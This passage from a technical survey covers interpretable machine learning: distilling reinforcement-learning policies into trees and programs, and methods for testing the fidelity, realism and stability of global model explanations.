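Suppose a tree has an independent 1 percent chance of disagreeing with the original policy at each of 100 steps. The chance that they never disagree is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, so nearly two thirds of runs contain at least one disagreement.

Some of these differences are harmless. But a driving agent that steers slightly wrong may end up on the roadside, where the original policy never drove, so the tree has no training data there. If the tree chooses wrongly at every step after its first mistake, the average number of wrong actions per run rises from 1 to about 37.

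Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed this problem for plain imitation, which records the original's states and actions and trains the surrogate to predict the actions. Let J be the expected total cost over T steps, with a cost between 0 and 1 at each step, and let ε be the surrogate's probability of disagreement on the states that the original visits. Then

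J(surrogate) ≤ J(original) + T²ε.

One factor of T counts the steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other counts the steps it can affect. In the example, T²ε is 100, which is the highest possible cost, so the bound guarantees nothing. With ε = 0.001, the bound on the extra cost is 10. In some problems, the extra cost does grow with the square of T.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It runs the surrogate, asks the original what it would have done in each state the surrogate reached, adds the answers to the data, refits the surrogate and repeats. If ε now stands for the probability of disagreement on the surrogate's own states, then

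J(surrogate) ≤ J(original) + uTε,

where u is the most that one different action can add to the total cost if the original takes over straight afterwards. With u = 2, T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the extra cost is at most 0.2. If one mistake can ruin the whole run, as when a robot falls over, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

DAgger is guaranteed to find a surrogate with a low ε only under further conditions. The training loss must be bounded and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), the number of rounds must grow roughly in proportion to uT, and some policy in the chosen class must imitate the original well on all the collected states. The simplest version of the theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round. Decision trees don't have a convex loss, so DAgger is only a sensible heuristic for them.

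Later theory makes plain imitation look better in one case and worse in two others. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the reward lost by imitating a deterministic policy grows at most linearly with T if training uses a logarithmic loss, all time steps share one set of parameters, and the policy class contains the original. A small tree usually cannot reproduce a neural network exactly, so the last condition usually fails. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, found that in that situation errors again grow with T for any method that adds up a loss over single steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, the error of plain imitation can grow exponentially with T, even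 in systems that look benign.

In experiments, querying the original policy on the states the surrogate itself visits helps a lot. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, fitted about 40,000 small policies to neural networks. They found that DAgger, which queries the original in this way, clearly beat plain imitation on simple control tasks and simulated robots.

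### VIPER

DAgger treats all disagreements alike, although some matter much more than others. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which concentrates on the states where a wrong action is expensive. It needs the original policy and its action values Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the original afterwards. The procedure is as follows:

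1. Run the current policy and collect the states it visits. In the first round this is the original, and in later rounds it is the latest tree.
2. Ask the original policy for its action in each state, and add the pairs to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Give each state the weight V(s) − min Q(s, a), which is the original's value minus the value of the worst action, and draw a new sample in which heavier states appear more often.
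4. Fit a decision tree to this sample with CART.
5. Repeat, and finally select the tree that does best in validation.

In Pong, a table-tennis video game, the choice of action matters little while the ball is far away. If the action values are 10, 9.9 and 9.9, the weight is 0.1. When the ball is about to pass the paddle, the values might be 10, 9 and 9. The weight is then 1, so the sample contains such states ten times as often. The weight depends only on the gap between the best and worst actions, so a state with two equally good actions and one terrible one counts heavily even if the tree's only error is to pick one good action instead of the other.

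| Task | Nodes in the tree | Return of the tree | Return of the network | What the researchers verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | How far five sample states can change before the action does |
| Toy Pong, with a wall as the opponent | 31 | 250 | 250 | The repaired tree never loses |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 | The pole stays up for the first ten steps |
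| Half-cheetah (a running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 | Nothing |

The first three returns are the highest possible. The cart-pole tree has one question and two actions, so it is easy to understand. Unweighted DAgger needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, about ten times as many as VIPER. Checking each of five states took under three seconds for the Pong tree. For a comparable network, a specialised tool took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes on four of the states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

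Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer can check, which is an easier goal than trees that a person can understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that nobody can work through an entire deep VIPER tree, even though anyone can trace a single decision through it. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) notes that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best possible trade-off between size and return.

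Kohler and colleagues measure these two kinds of readability separately, by the time a policy takes to compute one action and by the length of its code when written out step by step. Trees do well on the first measure because each decision follows a single path. A compact neural network can beat a tree on the second, which is closer to functional interpretability because it concerns the whole policy. No class of policy was best on every task. A small network gave the best trade-off between return and readability for LunarLander, in which the agent lands a spacecraft, and a tree gave the best trade-off for Pong.

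### Pruning large trees and training small ones

A large tree may contain a much smaller one that performs nearly as well. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) fitted trees with up to 1,024 leaves to networks for ten tasks. Their pruning method counts how often the policy visits each node, removes the least visited ones, and runs the smaller tree to check its return. If the return falls too far, the method restores the nodes and tries removing a smaller batch. This check is necessary because some rarely visited nodes are crucial, as with the rare hazards in the driving example.

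On a version of LunarLander with continuous thrust, the full tree scored 237, while pruned trees with 126 and 32 leaves scored 164 and 206. The scores varied by roughly 90 to 150 points, so the smaller pruned tree may have beaten the larger one by chance. The task counts as solved at 200, so the 32-leaf tree scores near that threshold. The method did much worse on two simulated robots. Even before pruning, the tree scored 5,023 on half-cheetah, compared with the network's 8,898, and 1,815 on a walking robot, compared with 3,917.

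Another option is to train the tree directly by reinforcement learning, with no original policy to imitate. This is difficult because a tree's splits are all-or-nothing. Moving a threshold slightly usually changes no action, so it provides no signal for gradient-based training. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) works around this with a method called SYMPOL, which uses the ordinary tree to choose actions but ignores the rounding in each split when calculating gradients. The table compares SYMPOL's average returns with those of trees fitted to a trained network. Higher is better, including for negative scores.

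| Task | SYMPOL | Fitted tree, depth 5 | Fitted tree, depth 8 | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a jointed arm) | −80 | −97 | −75 | −72 |
| Mountain car, continuous | 94 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −191 |
| LunarLander | −57 | −197 | −150 | 241 |

Across all tasks, SYMPOL's trees averaged 50.5 nodes, compared with 60.3 and 291.6 for the fitted trees. Direct training helped most on the pendulum. On LunarLander, every tree in these experiments failed badly. Ringer and Tokic's much larger tree scored 233 on the same task, so trees can do it, but SYMPOL did not find a small one that could. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), which reports the same experiments, suggests that trees are best suited to categorical environments, where splitting on one feature is natural. Physical motion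 often depends on combinations of position and speed, which a tree can only approximate with many small steps.

A third approach trains a soft tree, which follows all its branches at once with different weights, and then converts it into an ordinary tree. In the same experiments, this conversion lowered the pendulum score from −310 to −1,343.

### Programs and formulas

A program can do calculations that would take a decision tree many splits. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for programs that drive a simulated racing car. The researchers restricted the search with a sketch, a template that allows if-then choices between simple feedback controllers. They looked for programs that imitate a trained network, and they kept adding states that the current program reaches to the set on which they compared the two.

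One of the resulting programs for acceleration uses only two of the car's 29 sensors. If r is the engine speed and the car is almost exactly in the middle of the track, then

acceleration = 3.97·(0.44 − r) + 0.01·(sum of the last five gaps between 0.44 and r) + 48.79·(previous r − r).

Elsewhere on the track, the program uses 0.40 instead of 0.44. A reader can see that it holds the engine at a target speed and lowers the target slightly when the car is off-centre.

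The program was slower than the network, taking 62 seconds per lap on the easier track and 159 on the harder one, compared with 54 and 110 for the network. But on four tracks that neither had seen in training, the program finished every time and the network always crashed. Without the sketch, or without states from the program's own driving, the search found no program that could finish a lap on either training track.

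An experiment shows that much of the programs' advantage came from cautious driving, although many researchers took results like this as evidence that programs generalise better than networks. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the program succeeded because it drove more slowly, so they trained new networks with a reward that put less emphasis on speed. Of the 13 networks that learned the easier track, 76 percent also finished one of its two new tracks and 69 percent finished the other. All four that learned the harder track finished both of its new tracks. Training was unreliable, since 17 of 30 networks never learned the easier track and 11 of 15 never learned the harder one.

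A similar correction applies to Karel, a set of tasks for a robot on a grid. Programs had transferred from small grids to a 100×100 grid far better than networks that saw the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same few observations as the programs, plus its own last action. This network scored a perfect 1.00 on the large grid in four of five tasks, while the programs did so in two. Both failed almost completely on the fifth task, in which the robot has to collect markers. A short list of inputs may therefore help generalisation as much as a readable policy does.

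Formulas can be shorter still. *Discovering Symbolic Policies with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Landajuela et al., 2021) used a neural network to propose short formulas that compute the action. Across eight tasks, the formulas had a better average rank and average normalised return than seven leading deep reinforcement learning methods. A readable policy therefore need not perform worse, although these averages do not mean that the formulas did best on every task.

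### Images and memory

None of these policies is a readable function of raw pixels. VIPER's Pong tree takes positions and speeds as input, and Verma and colleagues' programs take sensor readings. Kohler and colleagues used versions of Atari games that supply a list of objects, but none of their small policies could solve Seaquest, a submarine game with 180 numerical inputs.

*Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses an object detector to supply the inputs to a formula that chooses actions. In the game AdventureIsland3, the formula scored 3,250 and the network it was trained to imitate scored 3,000. On the similar AdventureIsland2, without further training, the formula scored 1,950 and the network at most 150. But the detector's precision fell from 85 to 52 percent, and reading the formula would not show which objects the detector misses. The complete policy, from pixels to actions,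 includes both the detector and the formula, and only the formula is readable.

A different problem arises when the right action depends on an earlier observation. Suppose a sign at the start of a corridor shows which way to turn at the end. A tree that receives only the current view cannot do better than chance at the turn, however large it is. Verma and colleagues' programs can look back over recent observations, but the running sum in the formula above covers only the last five, so it would not include the sign in a longer corridor.

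A state machine can store the information in its current mode. Rajabpour and colleagues describe a car that leaves a tight parking space by alternating between "forward and left" and "back and right". It switches when it gets too close to the car in front or behind, and straightens up once it is clear. Each mode has a simple rule, and a diagram of the modes shows the whole policy. Rajabpour and colleagues also propose tasks that require a stack or a queue as a fairer test of programs, because networks have trouble learning such structures.

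### Does the surrogate explain the original?

A small tree can imitate a network and perform just as well, yet still mislead a reader about the network. In toy Pong, VIPER's 31-node tree averaged a perfect 250 over 50 games, as the network did. But when Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that the tree never loses, the verification tool found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moves back and forth and can miss the ball. The network did not have this fault, so someone who read the tree as an explanation would have wrongly attributed the fault to the network and learned nothing about any weaknesses the network did have.

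The racing programs differ more obviously from their network. On the easier track, the standard deviation of the steering actions was 0.13 for the program and 0.60 for the network, so the program steered much more smoothly. Ringer and Tokic's LunarLander tree scored 233, while the network scored only 149. The tree is therefore the better policy to use, but it is suspect as an explanation of the network, because two policies with such different results must behave differently.

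Equal returns are also weak evidence that a surrogate explains the original policy, as Bastani and colleagues show with an example that amounts to a corridor. The agent starts in the middle. A side door near the left end leads to a reward of 300, and the right end offers slightly less, say 299.5. The original policy goes left and takes the door. One surrogate always goes left. It agrees with the original on 99 of the 100 states it visits, but it walks past the door and gets nothing, so it would be useless as a replacement even though it describes the original's behaviour almost perfectly. Another surrogate always goes right. It gets 299.5, which makes it an excellent replacement, but it agrees with the original on only one state in 100 and explains nothing about it.

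| Purpose | Measure | States to use |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the original policy | Agreement with its actions | Those the original visits |
| Replace the original policy | Return, including the worst runs | Those the surrogate visits under its own control |

VIPER's training method suits a tree that will replace the original policy, because it uses states the tree itself visits and tolerates disagreements that lose little reward. To explain the original policy instead, an analyst could fit the tree to the states the original visits, weighting them equally. Accumulating errors are then less of a concern, since the original still chooses the actions and the tree only has to predict the next one. They become a concern again if the reader uses the tree to predict where the original will be 100 steps later.

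High average agreement can also hide failures on rare hazards like those in the driving example. If one state in 1,000 is hazardous, a tree that ignores hazards can still agree with the original policy 99.9 percent of the time, so agreement on dangerous states should be reported separately.

SYMPOL avoids the inference, because the tree that people read is the policy that acts. Marton and colleagues give an example from DistShift, a grid world where the agent has to avoid lava and reach a goal that is always in the top right corner. The tree solved the task, but its rules only kept an empty square on the agent's left and avoided stepping into lava. In effect, the agent followed the wall, which happened to lead to the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as did neural networks. They then trained a new tree with random positions, and it learned to recognise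 the goal and walk to it.

### From a rule to its consequences

The researchers could find the fault by reading the DistShift tree only because they also knew the map. The same rule, however easy to read, can have different results in different environments. Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and brakes when an obstacle is 20 metres away. If braking slows it by 5 metres per second every second, it needs 10²/(2·5) = 10 metres to stop. On ice, where braking might slow it by only 2 metres per second every second, it needs 25 metres and hits the obstacle.

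SYMPOL's tree for the mountain car has a similarly simple main rule, which is to accelerate in the direction the car is already moving. The engine is too weak to drive the car straight up the hill, but the rule makes the car climb higher with each swing until it reaches the top. A reader needs to know the shape of the hill and the strength of the engine to see this from the tree.

Simulation is the easiest way to fill this gap. The analyst runs the policy from many starting states and records how often it reaches each leaf of the tree, which leaf usually comes next, and what return follows. A tree with these figures beside its leaves describes both the policy and what typically happens when it runs. But simulation can miss rare failures. If 1 percent of starting states lead to a loss, there is about a 60 percent chance that 50 runs from random starting states will include no losses.

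Verification covers every starting state in a chosen region, but requires a mathematical model of the environment. In toy Pong, the ball moves in straight lines between bounces, and the tree divides the possible states into regions and takes one fixed action in each. The paddle and ball therefore follow a linear rule within each region, and a solver can search for a sequence of states that obeys these rules and ends in a loss. Bastani and colleagues used a solver to check that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same guarantee applies from its new position, so the game never ends. After they added one node to the tree to correct the faulty action, the solver found no counterexample.

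Such proofs hold only under their assumptions. The toy Pong proof assumes a minimum vertical speed for the ball and perfect bounces. The cart-pole proof covers ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. Bastani and colleagues had no model of Atari Pong, so they could check only how the action responds to small changes in a state, not whether the policy wins.

A perfect return does not guarantee good long-run behaviour. In a version of cart-pole where the cart should stay in place, the network and the tree both scored the maximum of 200, yet neither was stable, meaning that the system did not settle at the balance point. The reward only required the pole to stay above a certain height. Bastani and colleagues then fitted a three-node tree, with a linear formula in each leaf, to a controller from classical engineering. They proved, for a close approximation of the physics, that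 this tree brings the system to rest from any state in which position, speed, angle and rate of turn are all within 0.03 of balance.

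## Testing a global account: fidelity, unrealistic inputs and stability

Return measures how well a surrogate policy acts, but most global accounts, such as a set of curves or a list of important features, don't choose actions, so they need other tests. An analyst can measure how closely the account reproduces the model's outputs, check which inputs the method used, repeat the analysis on slightly different data, and try the same method on functions with a known structure.

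### Choosing a fidelity measure

Fidelity is the agreement between an account's predictions and the model's outputs, whether or not those outputs are correct. For a numeric output, such as a price or log-odds, the usual measure is explained variance,

R² = 1 − E[(f(X) − g(X))²] / Var(f(X)),

where f is the model and g is the account. A perfect account scores 1, and one that always gives the model's average output scores 0.

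For class probabilities, a suitable measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

Σₖ pₖ · ln(pₖ / qₖ),

where p contains the model's probabilities and q the account's. It is 0 only when the two agree. If the model gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the account gives 0.6 and 0.4, both predict the same label, but the divergence is 0.23. For clusterings, the adjusted Rand index ignores the arbitrary numbering, and for representations an analyst can compare distances instead of coordinates.

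Measuring fidelity by how often a surrogate's labels match the model's can mislead when one class is much larger than the other. Suppose a model predicts that 95 of 100 applicants will repay a loan and 5 will default. One surrogate predicts repayment for everyone. Another finds four of the five predicted defaults but also predicts default for four applicants the model expects to repay. Both surrogates agree with the model on 95 applicants, although only the second identifies any of the predicted defaults.

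| Measure | Always predicts repayment | Finds four of the five defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Agreement averaged over the two classes | 50% | 88% |
| Adjusted Rand index | 0 | 0.56 |
| R² on labels coded 0 and 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

The first surrogate ignores every input, so it explains nothing, yet it agrees with the model as often as the second. R² doesn't separate them either, because the squared difference between two labels is 1 when they disagree and 0 otherwise, so it also depends only on the number of disagreements. Averaging the agreement over the classes or using the adjusted Rand index does separate them.

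A ranking of features makes no predictions and therefore has no fidelity score, so the other tests matter more for it.

### Inputs that cannot occur

For regression models and classifiers, permutation importance is the loss of accuracy after shuffling one column. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column makes men as likely as women to be marked pregnant. Hooker and Mentch (2019; later version with Zhou, 2021) use this example in *Please Stop Permuting Features* to argue that shuffling dependent features forces a model to extrapolate. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2022), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, give the further examples of people who finished high school before they were born and patients whose systolic blood pressure is below their diastolic. Partial dependence and the most common versions of SHAP also create such inputs.

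Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 cases with ten features and an output equal to their weighted sum plus a little noise. Features x₁ to x₅ had weight 1 and x₉ had weight 1.2. When all the features were independent, shuffling ranked them correctly for linear models, random forests and neural networks. When x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, the ranking stayed correct for linear models, but in the forests and networks shuffling ranked both features above x₃, x₄ and x₅, and often above x₉.

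A smaller experiment shows how this happens. The output is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ is irrelevant but has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, so nearly all the training cases lie along a diagonal. No cases have a high x₁ and a low x₂. Some of the forest's trees base their predictions in that corner on cases where both features are high, and others on cases where both are low. Changing x₂ therefore changes the forest's prediction there, although it has little effect near the diagonal. Neural networks' predictions in the corners vary widely from one training run to the next.

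The resulting importance of x₂ is correct as a description of the forest over the whole square, because the forest responds to x₂ in the corners. But it exaggerates the role of x₂ on realistic inputs, and it is wrong as a description of the process that generated the data, which doesn't involve x₂.

Mase and colleagues give an extreme case with three binary features:

f = x₁ · x₂ · (1 − x₃).

Suppose a model f takes three binary features and outputs 1 for the combination (1, 1, 0) and 0 for the other seven. If (1, 1, 0) is impossible and the others are equally common, f is 0 for every realistic input, so no feature matters. But shuffling any one of the three columns creates the impossible combination in about 6 percent of rows, which makes all three features appear to matter.

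Both kinds of claim are useful. A bank needs realistic inputs to learn how its model treats actual applicants, while a security tester needs unrealistic ones to learn whether a nonsensical application could fool the model. Confusing the two kinds of claim is dangerous. Mase and colleagues cite work showing that an algorithm can treat real people unfairly and still appear fair when examined with SHAP and LIME, because these methods also query it on artificial inputs.

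### Restricted shuffling and its limits

One remedy is to shuffle a feature only in ways that respect its dependence on the others. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, propose the following steps:

1. Convert each feature to a standard normal scale, keeping the order of its values.
2. Predict the feature of interest from the other features.
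3. Shuffle the prediction errors among the rows and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

They tried this on a linear regression with pairwise interactions that predicts house values in Boston. With ordinary shuffling, the most important feature was the share of land zoned for large lots, with a score of about 220. The scores are mean squared errors, and the variance of the house values is only 84. With restricted shuffling, the score fell to 0.72. The score for the crime rate fell from about 95 to 0.65, and access to highways and the property tax rate became the most important features. SHAP had a similar problem with this regression. For a house with a predicted value of 6.0, the tax rate had a Shapley value of 448, and the calculation included a predicted value of about −1,000. A random forest trained on the same data was much less affected.

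However, the correction depends heavily on the method. A second restricted approach, which replaces a feature with an artificial copy called a knockoff, left the score for large lots at 54, 75 times the score from the first approach. Both approaches have a theoretical guarantee only if the features have a joint normal distribution after the first step. That step preserves the order of a feature's values, but categories such as blood group have no order.

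Restricted shuffling also changes the meaning of the score, which now measures only what a feature adds to the others. In the ten-feature simulation, the true score of x₁ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when its correlation with x₂ rises from 0 to 0.9, although its weight in the formula stays at 1. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* calls the lower score an underestimate. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, reply that it is a distortion only for some purposes. They prove that, with ideal models and squared error, restricted shuffling measures the same quantity as retraining without the feature, apart from a factor of two.

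Reyero Lobo and colleagues also defend ordinary shuffling. Applied to the true regression function instead of a fitted model, it would give a feature a score of zero exactly when the feature added no information to the others, under standard assumptions about noise. On this view, the false importance of x₂ in the forest is an estimation error. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) finds that models rely less on irrelevant features as the sample grows, but still recommends restricted methods for real data.

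This defence works for scientists who use a model to study the world, but not for someone who wants to understand the fitted model, because they also want to describe how the forest behaves in the empty corners of the input space. For functional interpretability, it is best to report importance on realistic inputs and describe behaviour on other inputs separately. Comparing the model's outputs on shuffled and real rows, as Borgonovo and colleagues do, is a quick way to see whether extrapolation matters, and *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test.

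### Does the account survive a new sample?

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, tested the stability of global interpretations on 25 (by their count) public tabular data sets, ranging from 71 to more than 52,000 rows. For classification and regression, they compared feature rankings from linear models, trees, forests, shuffling, Shapley values and several methods for neural networks. They also tested clustering methods, including k-means, hierarchical and spectral clustering, and nine dimension reduction methods, including t-SNE, UMAP and an autoencoder.

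They repeated each analysis on 100 random selections of 70 percent of the rows and compared the results. For rankings, the main measure was average overlap. It takes the share of features that two rankings have in common among their top 1, top 2 and so on up to the top k, and averages these shares:

average overlap = (1/k) · Σ |A_d ∩ B_d| / d, for d from 1 to k,

where A_d and B_d are the top d features in each ranking. For example, the rankings (age, income, debt) and (income, age, debt) have overlaps of 0, 1 and 1, which average 0.67. For clusterings, Gan and colleagues used the adjusted Rand index on the rows that two samples shared. For dimension reduction, they clustered the reduced data and compared the clusters in the same way, and they also added noise to the data and checked whether points kept the same neighbours.

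Many interpretations were unstable, and the results varied greatly between data sets. On one DNA data set, shuffling applied to a random forest had an average overlap above 0.9, while every other method was below 0.3. The rankings from one type of logistic regression scored 0.81 on tumour data and 0.22 on the DNA data. On average, random forests gave the most stable rankings, whether from shuffling or from their built-in importance scores, and Shapley values and neural-network methods gave the least stable. Clusterings were more stable than rankings, but different clustering methods often produced different clusters, with most adjusted Rand indices around 0.5.

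Among the dimension reduction methods, the autoencoder preserved points' neighbours most consistently but gave the least consistent clusters. An analyst should therefore test the property that readers will use, such as which points lie close together in a plot.

Average overlap also makes data sets with few features look more stable. Two random rankings of p features have an expected average overlap of (k + 1)/(2p) over their top k features. For the top ten, this is 0.42 with 13 features but 0.0004 with the 13,244 features of the tumour data. Most methods scored around 0.9 on a wine data set with 13 features, which is therefore less impressive than 0.81 on the tumour data.

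More accurate models did not generally give more stable interpretations. When Gan and colleagues plotted stability against accuracy within each data set, most of the fitted lines were flat, and only two had a significant slope. Across data sets, the relation was not significant for any method after correction for multiple tests. This is good evidence that accuracy doesn't guarantee stability, but weaker evidence that the two are unrelated, because most methods had similar accuracy on the same data and each comparison across data sets had only about a dozen points.

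For the supervised tasks, the study retrained the model on every sample, so its scores may reflect both changes in the function the model computes and changes in how the method describes similar functions. To test an account of one particular model, an analyst should keep the model fixed and repeat only the description, with new shuffles and a new sample of cases. Retraining is the right test for a scientist who wants a conclusion that doesn't depend on one model. Either way, the analyst should justify how the data are changed, because trust in the result depends on that justification, as *Veridical Data Science* (2019) argues. For example, resampling patients from one hospital imitates drawing another sample there, but doesn't show whether the account would hold at a different hospital.

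Stable accounts can still be wrong. Shuffling applied to random forests was among the most stable methods in the study, but it systematically overstated the importance of correlated features in Hooker and Mentch's simulations. Repeating it on new samples would reproduce the same error.

### Functions with known answers

The most direct way to find such errors is to test a method on a function whose structure is known. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is an early benchmark of this kind for language models that describe functions automatically. It contains more than 2,000 functions. Some are numeric formulas, some transform strings (by reversing a word, for instance), and others respond to a concept, such as road transport, or link facts, such as countries to their capitals. Some are harder because they include noise, combine two functions, or behave differently on a small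 part of the input range.

A language-model agent chose inputs, saw the outputs, and wrote a description in words, and for numeric and string functions also in code. A numeric description succeeded if

E[(f − g)²] / E[f²] < 0.1

for inputs between −128 and 128. For descriptions in words, a second language model had to use the description to pick the correct example out of three, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

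| Model | Numeric functions, code | String functions, code | String functions, words | Concepts, words | Facts, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70 billion parameters) | 1% | 1% | 33% | 34% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 13% | 66% | 39% | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 23% | 82% | 56% | 78% |

The best agent failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. Giving GPT-4 some relevant examples at the start raised its scores to 89 percent for concepts and 92 percent for facts. Much of its difficulty was therefore in finding informative inputs. GPT-4 often missed small regions where a function behaved differently. All these models date from 2023, and current ones are far more capable.

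The numeric test is lenient. In one published example, the function drops from 9.7 to 0.7 near x = 5.7. GPT-4 queried every whole number from −50 to 50, and the results showed the drop, but its description placed the drop between −6 and 0. The description would still pass, with a normalised error of only about 0.04, because the function is flat almost everywhere else. The measure also divides by the average square of f instead of the variance of f. Describing f = 100 + sin(x) as the constant 100 therefore gives an error of about 0.00005, which passes easily, although the R² is essentially zero.

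*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) cites FIND and two later projects from 2024: a multimodal interpretability agent and TracrBench, which uses language models to generate test cases. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) searches for models that AI agents can interpret reliably and uses language models to score them. The paper acknowledges that these scores may not reflect what people can understand.

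Known-answer tests have other weaknesses. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may remember a published analysis or rely on superficial cues instead of working out the answer, and that the reference explanation may be subjective or incomplete. Artificial functions also tend to have short descriptions, so success on them does not show that a method would recognise when a function has no short description. The known answer must also describe the function being explained. In the forest example, "x₂ has no effect" is true of the formula that generated the data but not of the trained forest, so a method could give the known answer and still be wrong about the model. FIND mostly avoids this by testing descriptions against the function that the agent queried.

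### When exact guarantees are feasible

All these tests rely on samples of inputs or functions, but an exact guarantee has to cover every possible input. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) analyses how much computation such a guarantee takes for classifiers with binary inputs and two classes. Many of its results also hold for numeric inputs.

Their central concept is a sufficient set of features. For a single input, a set is sufficient if fixing its features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A set is globally sufficient if it is sufficient for every input, which means the predictions depend on no feature outside it.

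Suppose a classifier predicts 1 if x₁ or x₂ is 1. For the input (1, 1), either feature alone is sufficient, so there are two minimal explanations. Globally, a sufficient set must contain both features. Bassan and colleagues prove that there is always exactly one minimal globally sufficient set, whereas the number of minimal sets for a single input can grow exponentially with the number of features.

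In the table, "easy" means that a known algorithm solves the problem in time polynomial in the size of the model. "Hard" means that no such algorithm exists unless P = NP, and "very hard" means that the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder still.

| Question | Scope | Decision tree | Linear classifier | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | One input | Easy | Easy | Hard |
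| Is this set of features sufficient? | All inputs | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| How small can a sufficient set be? | One input | Hard | Easy | Very hard |
| How small can a sufficient set be? | All inputs | Easy | Hard | Hard |
| Is this feature absent from every minimal sufficient set? | One input | Hard | Hard | Very hard |
| Is this feature absent from every minimal sufficient set? | All inputs | Easy | Hard | Hard |
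| If some features are fixed, how often does the prediction stay the same? | One input or all | Easy | Very hard | Very hard |

The results for linear classifiers may seem surprising, since a person can read their weights. Suppose a classifier predicts 1 when

6x₁ + 10x₂ + 14x₃ + x₄ ≥ 21.

The feature x₄ can change the prediction only if the other terms add up to exactly 20, which they do when x₁ and x₃ are 1 and x₂ is 0. If the threshold were 19, they would have to add up to 18, which is impossible, so x₄ would never affect the label despite its weight of 1. With 60 features, there are 2⁵⁹ combinations of the others to consider, although a table of possible totals gives the answer quickly when the weights are small whole numbers. The score itself doesn't have this problem, because every feature with a nonzero weight changes it. This is another reason to explain log-odds before labels.

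For a decision tree, an algorithm can check whether a set of features is globally sufficient by comparing pairs of leaves. The set is sufficient if, for every two leaves with different labels, the paths to them require different values of some feature in the set. A tree with 100 leaves needs at most 4,950 comparisons.

To find the minimal global set, an algorithm can start with all the features and remove each one in turn if the rest are still sufficient. The result is the same in any order, so 30 features need only 30 checks. For a neural network, a verification tool can do each check, though one check may take exponential time in the worst case. Finding the smallest sufficient set for a single input can require exponentially many of these checks. It may therefore be feasible to list exactly which features a network uses even where finding the smallest exact explanation of one prediction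 is not.

Such a list does not show how the features affect the output, and it covers impossible inputs as well as realistic ones. For the function x₁ · x₂ · (1 − x₃) with binary features, the minimal set contains all three features. But if the combination x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 is impossible and the analyst excludes it, the set is empty, because the output is always 0. Excluding impossible inputs can also mean that the minimal set is no longer unique. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal and the prediction is x₁, either feature alone is sufficient. Sparse categories create the same ambiguity for functional ANOVA.

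Approximate answers take much less computation. For any model, an analyst can use 10,000 random inputs to estimate, to within about one percentage point, how often a prediction stays the same. But a sample of this size can miss rare exceptions, as can a set of simulated runs of a policy.
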